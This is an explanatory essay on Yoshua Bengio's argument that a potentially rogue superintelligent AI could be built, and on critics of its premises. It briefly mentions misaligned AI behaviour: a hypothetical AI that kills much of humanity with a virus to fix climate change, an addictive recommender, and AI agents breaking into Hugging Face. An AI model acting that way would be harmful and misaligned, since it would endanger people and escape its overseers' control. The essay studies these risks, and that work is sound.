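# Could dangerous superintelligent AI be built once its principles are known? The argument and its critics

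## The argument and its terms

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word superintelligence for an AI system that is smarter than humans in all areas. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would qualify only if it also outdid the best lawyers, chemists and negotiators at their own work. Since the 1960s, scientists and philosophers have argued about whether people could build such a machine and whether it would be dangerous. In May 2023, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out a short argument on both points in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post on his website. He concluded that a superintelligent system able to cause a catastrophe could be built as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known, and he called knowing them "only a matter of time".

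Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, describes him as the most cited scientist alive and one of three "godfathers" of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They earned the name for their work on deep neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, which learn from examples and are loosely inspired by brain cells.

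Bengio came to the subject late. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a June 2023 follow-up to his May post, he says that he used to think superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, but shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" at the time. He wrote the May post because AI scientists disagreed deeply about whether people could lose control of powerful systems, and he thought much of the discussion was unclear about how a catastrophe could happen at all. The post sets out definitions, hypotheses and claims one after another, so that readers can point to the one they reject.

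In 2023 Bengio also wrote that AI systems dangerous enough to escape human control did not yet exist. By September 2026, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he was calling recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In one of them, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. He wants international controls like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). But he has become more hopeful about a technical remedy. He told Fortune that he is now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, aims to build such AI.

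### The terms

The systems that alarmed Bengio in 2023 were large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "she put the kettle on for a cup of", such a program assigns a high probability to "tea" and a very low one to "gravel". Trained on enough text, it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation.

Prediction is the first stage of training. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For example, a program might play a board game many thousands of times, and after each game an automatic procedure adjusts it to make the moves that led to wins more likely. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio compares this to the way people train animals. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason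 through problems, operate software and behave in ways that human raters approve of.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce goal-directed systems, which choose actions for their expected results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, a research non-profit's summary of Bengio's post, contrasts such systems with toasters and calculators, tools that do one thing when a person uses them. When engineers use an AI system to cool a data centre, they give it a target, and it has to find the settings that reach that target. Words like "goal" and "seek" can mislead, and Bengio explains in his 2026 post that he uses them as shorthand, as one might speak of a plant seeking sunlight. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to want anything in the human sense.

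A goal usually brings subgoals with it. Someone who asks an AI assistant to get them to Geneva by Tuesday has implicitly given it the subgoal of getting a ticket. The assistant acts autonomously if it pays for the flight by itself, but not if it finds a flight and waits for a human to approve it. Bengio defines an "autonomous goal-directed intelligent entity" as something that sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of goals that humans provided, and can act on them.

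Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values. This is difficult because developers have to train a system on something they can measure, which is often a poor stand-in for what they care about. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a social media app whose makers train its AI to keep people scrolling. If the AI does this so well that some users end up addicted, it is misaligned even though it has met its target.

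The last term, "potentially rogue AI", is Bengio's own. He first defines it as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Despite the word "rogue", the definition also covers obedient systems, such as one that faithfully carries out a murderer's instructions. Bengio treats that case as the fastest route to disaster.

### The argument in five steps

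With the wording slightly shortened, the argument runs as follows.

1. Hypothesis 1: Human-level intelligence is possible in machines, because brains are biological machines.
2. Hypothesis 2: A computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass humans, because computers have technological advantages that brains lack.
3. Claim 1: If both hypotheses hold, an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligent AI could be built.
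4. Claim 2: Such an AI would be potentially rogue if it were not sufficiently aligned with human rights and values.
5. Claim 3: If both hypotheses hold, a potentially rogue AI could be built as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

Bengio supports Hypothesis 1 by appealing to a consensus among biologists that the human brain is a complex machine. If people could work out the principles by which it produces intelligence, they should be able to build something that matches it. He thinks one can reject this argument only by claiming that human intelligence has some supernatural ingredient or by denying computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists in computations that do not depend on the material carrying them out, much as a sum has the same answer on an abacus and on a phone.

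His case for Hypothesis 2 is about hardware. An AI system on one computer can copy itself to many others and pool what all the copies learn, and it can read far more text than any person could in a lifetime. In the FAQ he adds that computers can exchange trillions of a model's learned numbers at high speed, while people talking to each other exchange a few bits per second. He concedes that evolution gave the brain built-in tricks for learning, called inductive biases, some of which the AI of 2023 lacked.

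Claim 1 requires an AI with goals, which neither hypothesis provides. For these, Bengio relies on existing engineering. Developers already know how to train goal-directed systems "at some level of performance" by reinforcement learning, and Auto-GPT, a program from early 2023, showed how easily people could turn a language model with little agency of its own into something that pursues a goal. He argues that Claim 1 follows when such methods are combined with superintelligence. He also expects that people will be able to state the goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could specify a vicious one.

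Claim 2 is close to being true by definition, as Bengio says himself. A system smarter than all humans, including at understanding and influencing human emotions, could behave in catastrophically harmful ways if its goals did not guarantee respect for human needs, and that is what "potentially rogue" means. In his example, an AI told to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm and humans were the main obstacle to the goal. He accepts that engineers may one day learn to align such systems, but answers that nobody has managed it yet and that a small misalignment could have large effects when the machine is so much more powerful than the people around it.

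To get from there to Claim 3, Bengio uses a further premise that he does not number: someone could build the superintelligent system without aligning it. He cites more than two decades of research suggesting that alignment is hard, and infers that failing to achieve it is "clearly possible". This premise is easy to accept, because a builder could leave out alignment even if it turned out to be easy. The phrase "as soon as" is harder to justify, because nothing in the four earlier lines mentions time.

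### "Could be built", not "will be built"

In Claim 3, Bengio argues only that a potentially rogue AI could be built, "not that a potentially rogue AI will necessarily be built". Even if one were built, it would not necessarily do harm, because he defines a potentially rogue AI as one that could do great harm. A reader may therefore accept all five lines of the argument and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Bengio uses the rest of the post to argue that a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, citing malicious builders, badly specified goals and competition among companies and armies.

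In the FAQ a month later he put the distance between "could" and "will" into a formula. He asked experts to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change much:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
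- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, calculated as if the two were independent once A is given. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives A a probability of 50 per cent, B 10 per cent, C 40 per cent and D 90 per cent. The middle factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.46, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.46 × 0.1, which is 2.3 per cent. Being certain of A would only double that figure. A worried and an unworried expert could therefore disagree mostly about the later factors, which Claim 3 does not address. Statement A is also stronger than anything in the five steps, because it includes a date and a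 price.

A figure of 2.3 per cent would not reassure Yoshua Bengio, who said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*) that even a 1 per cent chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him.

### Good's argument of 1965

The argument descends from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.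 The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a prediction that the website Boys Who Cried AI lists as failed.

Bengio's version of the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so refuting the explosion would not refute the five steps. In his Hypothesis 2, machines surpass humans through copying, memory and bandwidth, none of which requires a machine to redesign itself. His FAQ mentions that a superhuman AI could create smarter versions of itself, and he worries about how fast that might go, but he treats this as something that would make matters worse.

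Bengio's additions to Good's argument are mostly about danger. Good mentions docility only as a condition on the promise of a last invention, whereas Bengio asks what goals the machine would have, who would set them and what would happen if they were slightly wrong. Good also wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine", as though the first one settled everything. Bengio worries that many people could follow the recipe, so that one or a few people bent on mass murder would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He estimates in the FAQ that cutting access to such systems a thousandfold would cut the overall risk by almost as much. Good held that the survival of man depends on building the machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but Bengio in 2023 wanted to ban powerful AI systems with autonomy and agency.

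Good believed that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. This is an early form of Bengio's condition that the principles must be known.

### Where the critics attack

Critics of Bengio's conclusion reject different parts of his argument. Some philosophers deny Hypothesis 1 because they think that running a program can never amount to thinking, or that thinking depends on living tissue. Other critics accept that the brain is a machine but deny that Claim 1 follows. They argue that nature may have produced intelligence but people lack the means to do the same, and a few offer mathematical proofs that the task is intractable. Others dispute Hypothesis 2 because they doubt that advantages in speed, memory and copying would make machines superior in every area.

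Another objection to Claim 1 is that a superintelligent system might only answer questions and pursue no goals. Bengio has some sympathy with this. He wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes his team's recent attempt to design such a system. But he thinks developers would have to choose to build one, and Claim 1 is about what they could build if they chose otherwise.

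The FAQ discusses several objections to the later steps. One is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people value, so it would become aligned without special effort. This objection targets the worry behind Claims 2 and 3. Another is that the principles may be much further off than they look, just as a climber may reach the top of a mountain and find a higher one behind it. This challenges the phrase "only a matter of time" but not Claim 3, which covers only what happens once the principles are known. Critics who stress the cost of chips, data and electricity do dispute Claim 3, specifically the words "as soon as", because a person can know how to build something without being able to build it.

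Others accept all five steps but deny that they add up to much of a threat, because if many people have safe and powerful AI systems, those systems could help defend against a rogue one. LeCun, who has often debated Bengio, does not think that today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, Fortune reports. That opinion by itself doesn't contradict any of the five steps, which are about systems that do not exist yet. Bengio mentions another complaint at the start of his post, that talk of rogue AI distracts from harms already occurring, such as discrimination and disinformation. This doesn't contradict the steps either, and someone who makes the complaint could fully accept Claim 3.

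## What "could be built" and "only a matter of time" mean

Claim 3 is about what people could build, and "could" has several meanings. A tower three kilometres high is physically possible, because no law of nature forbids it and many mountains are taller. It is feasible only if engineers could build it with the knowledge, time and resources that they have or could get. A feasible tower might still not be affordable. Physicists can make gold from lead in particle accelerators, for example, but at a cost far above the price of gold. An affordable tower is not necessarily likely, since a government that could afford one might not want it. And even if nobody is likely to build the tower this century, it may be certain that somebody eventually will, provided that people go on building towers for long enough.

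These five claims are easy to confuse because evidence for one is often some evidence for the next. Predictions with dates add to the confusion. Someone might think superintelligence is likely by 2040 but not certain ever to arrive, for instance because they expect governments to ban it if it has not been built by then.

In Hypothesis 1, Bengio claims only that human-level intelligence is physically possible in a machine. In Claims 1 and 3, "could be built" has to mean at least that building the system is feasible, because a machine that nobody can ever make is not dangerous. He brings up affordability only in the FAQ. He uses "only a matter of time", which suggests eventual certainty, about knowing the recipe. In the same sentence he asks separately how long it would then take until someone builds the system.

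Some critics deny that superintelligent AI is even possible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that even human-level AI is impossible, not just distant or difficult, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that engineers would have to model. Critics who accept the possibility start by disputing whether building it is feasible.

### Niagara Falls, hash functions and flying pigs

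Something can be physically possible but far from feasible. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of Niagara Falls. Whatever the water there did in the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it happened, but people may never be able to repeat it on purpose. They would have to turn the phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into a detailed list of where all the water was, then put the water there with a precision that nobody has. Small errors would grow until the copy looked nothing like the original.

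A footnote on the page adds an example from computing. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint takes a fraction of a second, but finding a file that produces a given fingerprint is far harder. If the fingerprint is 256 bits long, random guessing would take about 10^77 guesses, and for a good hash function nobody knows a method that does much better. Yet if the fingerprint came from a file, a matching file certainly exists.

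In both examples, people already know the principles. Physicists have known the equations for flowing water since the nineteenth century, and the code of the common hash functions is public. People can evidently know how something works without knowing how to make it. So for Claim 3 to hold, "the required principles" must include how to make a superintelligent system, since a theory of how intelligence works might not be enough.

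AI Impacts thinks intelligence is unlike the waterfall, but says little more than that the same difficulties "don't appear to apply". A better reason is that the target is much larger. Only one arrangement of water counts as Niagara Falls ten minutes ago, whereas a vast number of different programs might count as superintelligent, and nobody needs to copy a particular brain. Someone trying to guess a file from its hash also can't tell when they are close, because changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash. AI developers can tell, because a slightly better system usually gets a slightly better score, and their training methods depend on such scores.

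The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reject this optimism in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offering a mathematical proof that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow astronomically as the situations become more complex. If the proof applies to what AI companies are doing, the search for a machine mind is more like the hash function than AI Impacts supposes.

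They take their motto from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Fodor was answering Steven Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?*, which defends the theory that the human mind is a system of computational organs shaped by natural selection. The two were arguing about how to explain existing human minds, but Fodor's remark is an equally good objection to the view that Hypothesis 1 settles what engineers can do.

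How much the remark about flying pigs proves depends on whether flying includes travelling by plane. Nobody can breed a pig with working wings, but breeders do ship pigs by air. Similarly, a machine that behaves as humans do may be much harder to build than one that gets better results than humans. Bengio's argument requires only the second kind of machine, while the proof that van Rooij and colleagues offer is about human-like behaviour.

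Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a procedure that would find it in a realistic amount of time, and a proof that the procedure works. It is fair to require that such a procedure exist, but too strict to require that someone already have it, along with a proof. Nobody had either for powered flight in 1890, yet a person who called it only a matter of time would have been right.

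### Bengio's wording

Bengio shifts from one sense of "could" to another without saying so, most importantly between his two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is only about what is possible, but when he starts arguing for Hypothesis 2, he restates it as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". Birds showed that flight was possible many thousands of years before anyone understood how it worked. The restatement follows from Hypothesis 1 only if people have also already worked out how brains produce intelligence, or have found some other way to produce it.

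Bengio probably did not mean this. If accepting Hypothesis 1 meant accepting that people understand the principles, then the condition in Claim 3, "as soon as" they are known, would add almost nothing. His summary also refers to "the future where we know how to build superintelligent AIs", so he did not think that people knew how in 2023. The sensible reading is "if Hypothesis 1 is correct, and if people come to understand the principles". With that change, his argument for Hypothesis 2 can proceed, but people have yet to find the principles.

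The phrase "only a matter of time" has a similar problem. Bengio writes that knowing the recipe for a rogue AI is only a matter of time "according to Claim 3". But Claim 3 is a conditional, so it doesn't imply that people will ever discover the principles. To conclude that they will, one must also assume that people can discover them and will keep looking for long enough.

Bengio gives evidence for both elsewhere in the post. He points to great progress on several aspects of human intelligence, such as learning from examples and using language skilfully, and says there are already "many clues" about the principles behind the brain. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, though Claim 3 adds nothing to it. In the FAQ, he treats the matter as a forecast himself by asking experts for a probability.

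Bengio relies on Claim 3 again when he discusses people who would use AI for mass murder. He writes that a "publicly available recipe" "will be feasible under Claim 3", but Claim 3 does not cover publication. The first people to learn the recipe might be the staff of one company, and they might keep it secret. One would have to assume that they will publish or leak it, or that outsiders will rediscover it, and also that a small group could afford to follow it. Bengio is more careful in his summary, where he says what would happen "if" a recipe is discovered and generally accessible. He later writes that AI systems could "rapidly surpass" human intelligence "as argued with claim 3", although Claim 3 does not cover speed either. The nearest support is his point under Hypothesis 2 about copies pooling what they learn.

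None of this refutes him. On the most charitable reading, he makes a conditional claim about what people could build once they know the principles, and a separate forecast that they will learn them. If nobody ever found the principles, the forecast would be false, but Claim 3 would still be true, though it would give no reason to worry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, provided that they do not stop scientific and technological development. If both this conjecture and Hypothesis 1 were true, human-level AI would be certain to arrive eventually as long as research continued.

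Taken literally, the conjecture is too strong. The laws of physics seem to allow recreating ten minutes of Niagara Falls, but there is little reason to think that anyone will ever be able to do it. A defender could restrict the conjecture to capabilities that are not hopelessly hard to achieve. But then they would have to show that superintelligence is one of those capabilities, which returns to the question of feasibility.

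### AI Impacts' ten steps

AI Impacts tries to bridge the same gap in small steps and states its confidence in most of them. Its target is slightly easier to reach than Bengio's. By "superhuman AI" it means a set of systems that together match humans at virtually all tasks but need only surpass them substantially at some. The table lists the ten steps in shortened form.

| Step | Claim | How firmly AI Impacts puts it |
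|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-level intelligence is physically possible | Human brains "prove" it |
| 2 | Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit of intelligence | No careful accounting seen |
| 3 | Artificial minds have some advantages over human ones | "Moderately strong" reasons |
| 4 | Superhuman AI is physically possible | Very likely |
| 5 | Its being possible means that creating it is feasible | "Strongly suggestive" |
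| 6 | Current AI has abilities like those of human minds, so similar methods could match them | "Weakly suggesting" |
| 7 | Creating superhuman AI is feasible | Very likely |
| 8 | Superhuman AI would be very valuable | It "would appear" so |
| 9 | People will have large incentives to create it | "Relatively uncertain" |
| 10 | People will create it | "Likely" |

The steps about physical possibility are the strongest, but AI Impacts finds a complication in them. A single brain does not prove that human-level intelligence, as AI Impacts defines it, is possible, because nobody can do every job as well as the best person at that job. Perhaps each brain has room for only one career, and a machine that could do them all would need far more storage and cost far more. AI Impacts therefore takes the whole human population as its proof, and counts the cost of a task as the cost of the one person who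 does it. How far machines could surpass people depends on the task, since people already play noughts and crosses perfectly but are far from perfect at Go. Human brains also evolved under limits on energy use and on head size at birth that engineers do not face.

However, the evolution of human intelligence doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce, only that it is possible. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that happened on only one Earth-like planet in 10^1,000.

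The argument is weakest on feasibility. AI Impacts admits that something can be possible without being feasible. It notes that people create human-level intelligence whenever they have children, but rightly doesn't rely on this, since parents do not design their children's brains and could not use the same process to make a different kind of mind. Its case for feasibility therefore rests on the judgement that intelligence is unlike the waterfall, and on the evidence of existing AI. In 2022 this evidence was that programs could recognise images and write human-like text. AI Impacts thought it weakly suggestive, but AI systems have become far more capable since, so it now deserves more weight than the page gives it. Unlike facts about brains, it also bears directly on what engineers can do.

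The last three steps of AI Impacts' argument go from superhuman AI being feasible to its being created. AI Impacts estimates that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, since it could do most human work better or more cheaply. Something can be valuable to the world without being profitable for its maker, but AI Impacts expects creators to capture a substantial part of the value, as software companies do. It concedes that social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive. The argument does not address what development would cost, or whether anyone could afford it. The prospect of an enormous return makes it easier to raise money but does not guarantee raising enough.

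Hedges like these make the conclusion less certain than any single step. Suppose a reader gives a 90 per cent chance that superhuman AI is possible, a 90 per cent chance that it is feasible if possible, and a 90 per cent chance that people will create it if it is feasible. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. AI Impacts calls the creation of superhuman AI "very likely" at the top of the page but only "likely" in the tenth step, and gives no date in either place.

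### The arithmetic of "a matter of time"

People often defend an undated prediction by saying that anything with some chance of happening each year must eventually happen. Suppose researchers have a 2 per cent chance each year of discovering the principles of superintelligence, if they have not already done so. The chance that they fail for 50 years in a row is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so their chance of succeeding within 50 years is about 64 per cent. Within 100 years it is about 87 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

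Now suppose that the chance starts at 2 per cent but shrinks by a tenth each year, to 1.8 per cent, then 1.62 per cent, and so on. Writing p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the yearly chances, the probability of success at any time is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

With these numbers, the chance that researchers ever make the discovery is only about 18 per cent, even if they keep trying for ever and have some chance of succeeding every year.

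In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) used the same mathematics to show that if the yearly chance of war falls by a constant proportion, the probability that war ever comes stays below 1, whatever the starting chance. That probability goes to 1 if the yearly chance does not fall, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if a yearly chance of 2 per cent falls by a tenth in the first year, by a twentieth in the next, and by half the previous proportion each year after that, it levels off at about 1.6 per cent, which still makes the event certain eventually. So an event can be "only a matter of time" even if its yearly chance falls, as long as it does not fall too fast.

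Success can also be certain eventually but take too long to matter. If the chance of success is 2 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the yearly chances add up to infinity, and success is eventually certain. But the probability of having succeeded would take roughly 600 trillion years to reach one half. A claim that something is only a matter of time therefore needs a rough date to be of practical use.

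The yearly chance of a discovery might well rise, because researchers build on earlier findings and the field may attract more people and money. If the chance started at 2 per cent and grew by a tenth each year, the probability of success would pass 64 per cent after 19 years instead of 50 years. The yearly chance could also fall if researchers ran out of easy ideas or governments restricted their work.

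The yearly chance of success should also fall for anyone who is unsure whether people can discover the principles at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that people can discover them and that, if they can, researchers have a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year. At the start, the yearly chance of success is 70 per cent of 5 per cent, or 3.5 per cent. After 50 years of failure, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers the 70 per cent to about 15 per cent and the yearly chance to about 0.8 per cent. Even with unlimited time, the probability at the start that researchers will ever succeed is only 70 per cent. Bengio is therefore justified in saying "only a matter of time" only if he is already close to certain that people can find the principles.

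## The human brain as proof that machine intelligence is possible

Bengio's argument that people can find the principles starts with the brain, but he gives Hypothesis 1 only a paragraph. The philosopher David Chalmers had already argued for something similar at length in *The Singularity* (2010), which breaks the case into premises so that opponents can see exactly what they would have to deny. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a much lower bar than superintelligence.

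### The emulation argument

Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce, roughly, how its owner behaves. Chalmers argues:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops people from using their capacities, there will be AI before long.

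"Before long" means within centuries.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees no sign that the brain is an exception. Someone could still deny that the brain is a machine by following René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind moves the body. Such a mind would have to make brain cells fire when physics alone would not, and nobody has yet observed this. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical steers behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. He does not regard the question as entirely settled.

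The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain is harder to defend. Chalmers argues first that the brain consists of microscopic physical processes, which a simulation can follow as closely as anyone likes, and second that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines and have met no obvious limit. The first argument is only about what is possible in principle, and it applies equally to the water at Niagara Falls. But a brain emulation only has to behave roughly as a person would, so small errors matter less than they would in a copy of the waterfall.

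Nobody could simulate a brain atom by atom, so any simulation would have to leave out some physical detail. An essay in The New Atlantis argues that a complete simulation can't succeed until someone finds out which of the brain's physical properties can be left out. The computing power needed depends enormously on the answer. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives figures for simulating one neuron, or brain cell, in real time. A very simple model takes about 1,000 calculations per second, a model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so the total ranges from about 10^14 to 10^21 calculations per second. Supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, so computing power is still an obstacle only if the most detailed models are necessary.

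*Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the opening essay of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky rejects the idea that simulations can follow microscopic processes arbitrarily closely. He also suggests that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds with what he calls "seat-of-the-pants" estimates. He expects scientists to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. These estimates are reasonable, but a premise that rests on them is a forecast, unlike the premise that the brain is a machine, which is a finding of biology.

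### Behaviour without understanding

The remaining premise, that an emulated brain would be AI, seems to draw on computational functionalism. Functionalists think that what makes something a belief or a pain is its function, meaning what causes it and what it causes. If a chess player loses a knight and uses a bottle cap instead, the cap is a knight as long as both players move it like one. Bengio applies this view to consciousness as well as intelligence. Chalmers agrees that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same mental life, but he designed his argument not to depend on that claim.

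The American philosophers John Searle and Ned Block deny that an emulation would have to be intelligent. In Searle's best-known example, the Chinese room, a man replies to notes in Chinese by looking up the symbols in an English rule book. His replies are perfect, but he doesn't understand any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer makes nobody wet. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would seem intelligent, but it would only be looking up its replies.

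Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but he also avoids them by stipulating that, in his argument, intelligence means a system's behaviour and its dispositions to behave. If a machine's outputs appear superintelligent, he says, the machine will transform the world whether or not it truly thinks.

This answer is enough for Bengio's purposes. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated chess player does beat people, because a chess move is information and a simulated move works as well as any other. The same is true of computer code, battle plans and the genetic sequence of a virus. If the sequence is correct, it is dangerous even if nothing inside the machine understood it. So Bengio could drop his claim about consciousness without weakening his argument. Searle, who thinks the brain is a biological machine, could then accept Hypothesis 1, as long as "human-level intelligence" refers only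 to what a machine can do.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Some critics think that no computer could even behave as people do, so defining intelligence by behaviour does not answer them. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued for this view using a theorem published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself, so it cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

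A computer also works by fixed rules from a fixed starting point. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, inferred that for every computer there is a truth it cannot produce but a person can see. He concluded that the mind is not a machine, which contradicts the opening premise of the emulation argument. A programmer could add that truth to the computer's assumptions, but the result would be a different computer with a different truth it could not produce. Lucas argued that even a computer with a procedure for adding such truths forever would have a truth it could not produce.

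The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the sentence is true. The person would have to know that the system is consistent, and there is no reason to think anyone could know this about a system as complicated as a brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes two more objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that people may never understand their own workings well enough to write down their own Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, so people seem to have the same kind of blind spots as machines.

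Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake and correct themselves when they notice. He added that anyone who thinks at all must assume that they themselves are consistent. But that assumption could be false even if people have to make it.

The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose developed a subtler version in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. In simplified form, suppose I discover that a formal system, F, captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F, I get a larger system, F′, which is also sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But I am now equivalent to F′, which cannot prove that sentence. From this contradiction, Penrose concludes that no formal system captures all my reasoning.

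Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found no obvious flaw in this version, but traced the contradiction to a different assumption, that I know my own reasoning to be sound. Imagine any reasoner who can do arithmetic, who knows what it believes, and who is certain that its beliefs contain no contradiction. Write B(G) for "the reasoner believes G", and construct a sentence G that is true exactly when B(G) is false. The trouble then comes in three steps:

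1. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that B(G) is false, because that follows from G. It would also believe that B(G) is true, because it knows what it believes. So it would believe a contradiction.
2. The reasoner can work this out for itself. It is certain that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe G.
3. But G is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it, so the reasoner now believes G and, by the first step, a contradiction.

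None of these steps depends on the reasoner being a computer, so they would apply just as well to an immaterial soul. The contradiction Penrose found is therefore no evidence that people are not computers, since being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction either way. People may well be sound, but they cannot be completely certain of it. This is the best explanation of where the arguments from Gödel go wrong.

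Even if Lucas were right, Bengio's argument would hardly be affected. Lucas allows that machines might do better than people in "nearly all respects", and calls the question they cannot answer "rather niggling". A machine could fail to recognise its own Gödel sentence and still design a deadly virus. Lucas also accepts that a sufficiently complicated construction might begin to have a mind of its own. He says it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act", but the change of name would not make it any less dangerous.

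### Machines that are not ordinary computers

Penrose, unlike Lucas, does not deny that the brain is a physical mechanism. He thinks it uses quantum processes that no computer can simulate, so he rejects the claim that a computer could emulate it. But in an interview for Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he said that someone who could harness those processes might build "a non-human (maybe not even a biological) device that is genuinely intelligent". Chalmers uses this concession. His argument does not require AI to run on a classical computer, or to be a computer at all, so engineers could build those quantum processes into their machine.

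This reply leaves AI possible but implies that it could take longer to build, because Penrose says that nobody knows how to harness the processes. It helps Bengio less than it helps Chalmers, because Hypothesis 2 is about computers and relies on how easily they copy themselves and pool what they learn. A device that depended on delicate quantum states might lack that advantage, since quantum mechanics does not allow an unknown state to be copied exactly. Bengio's argument therefore depends on Penrose being wrong about the brain. There is little reason to think Penrose is right, since the argument from Gödel fails.

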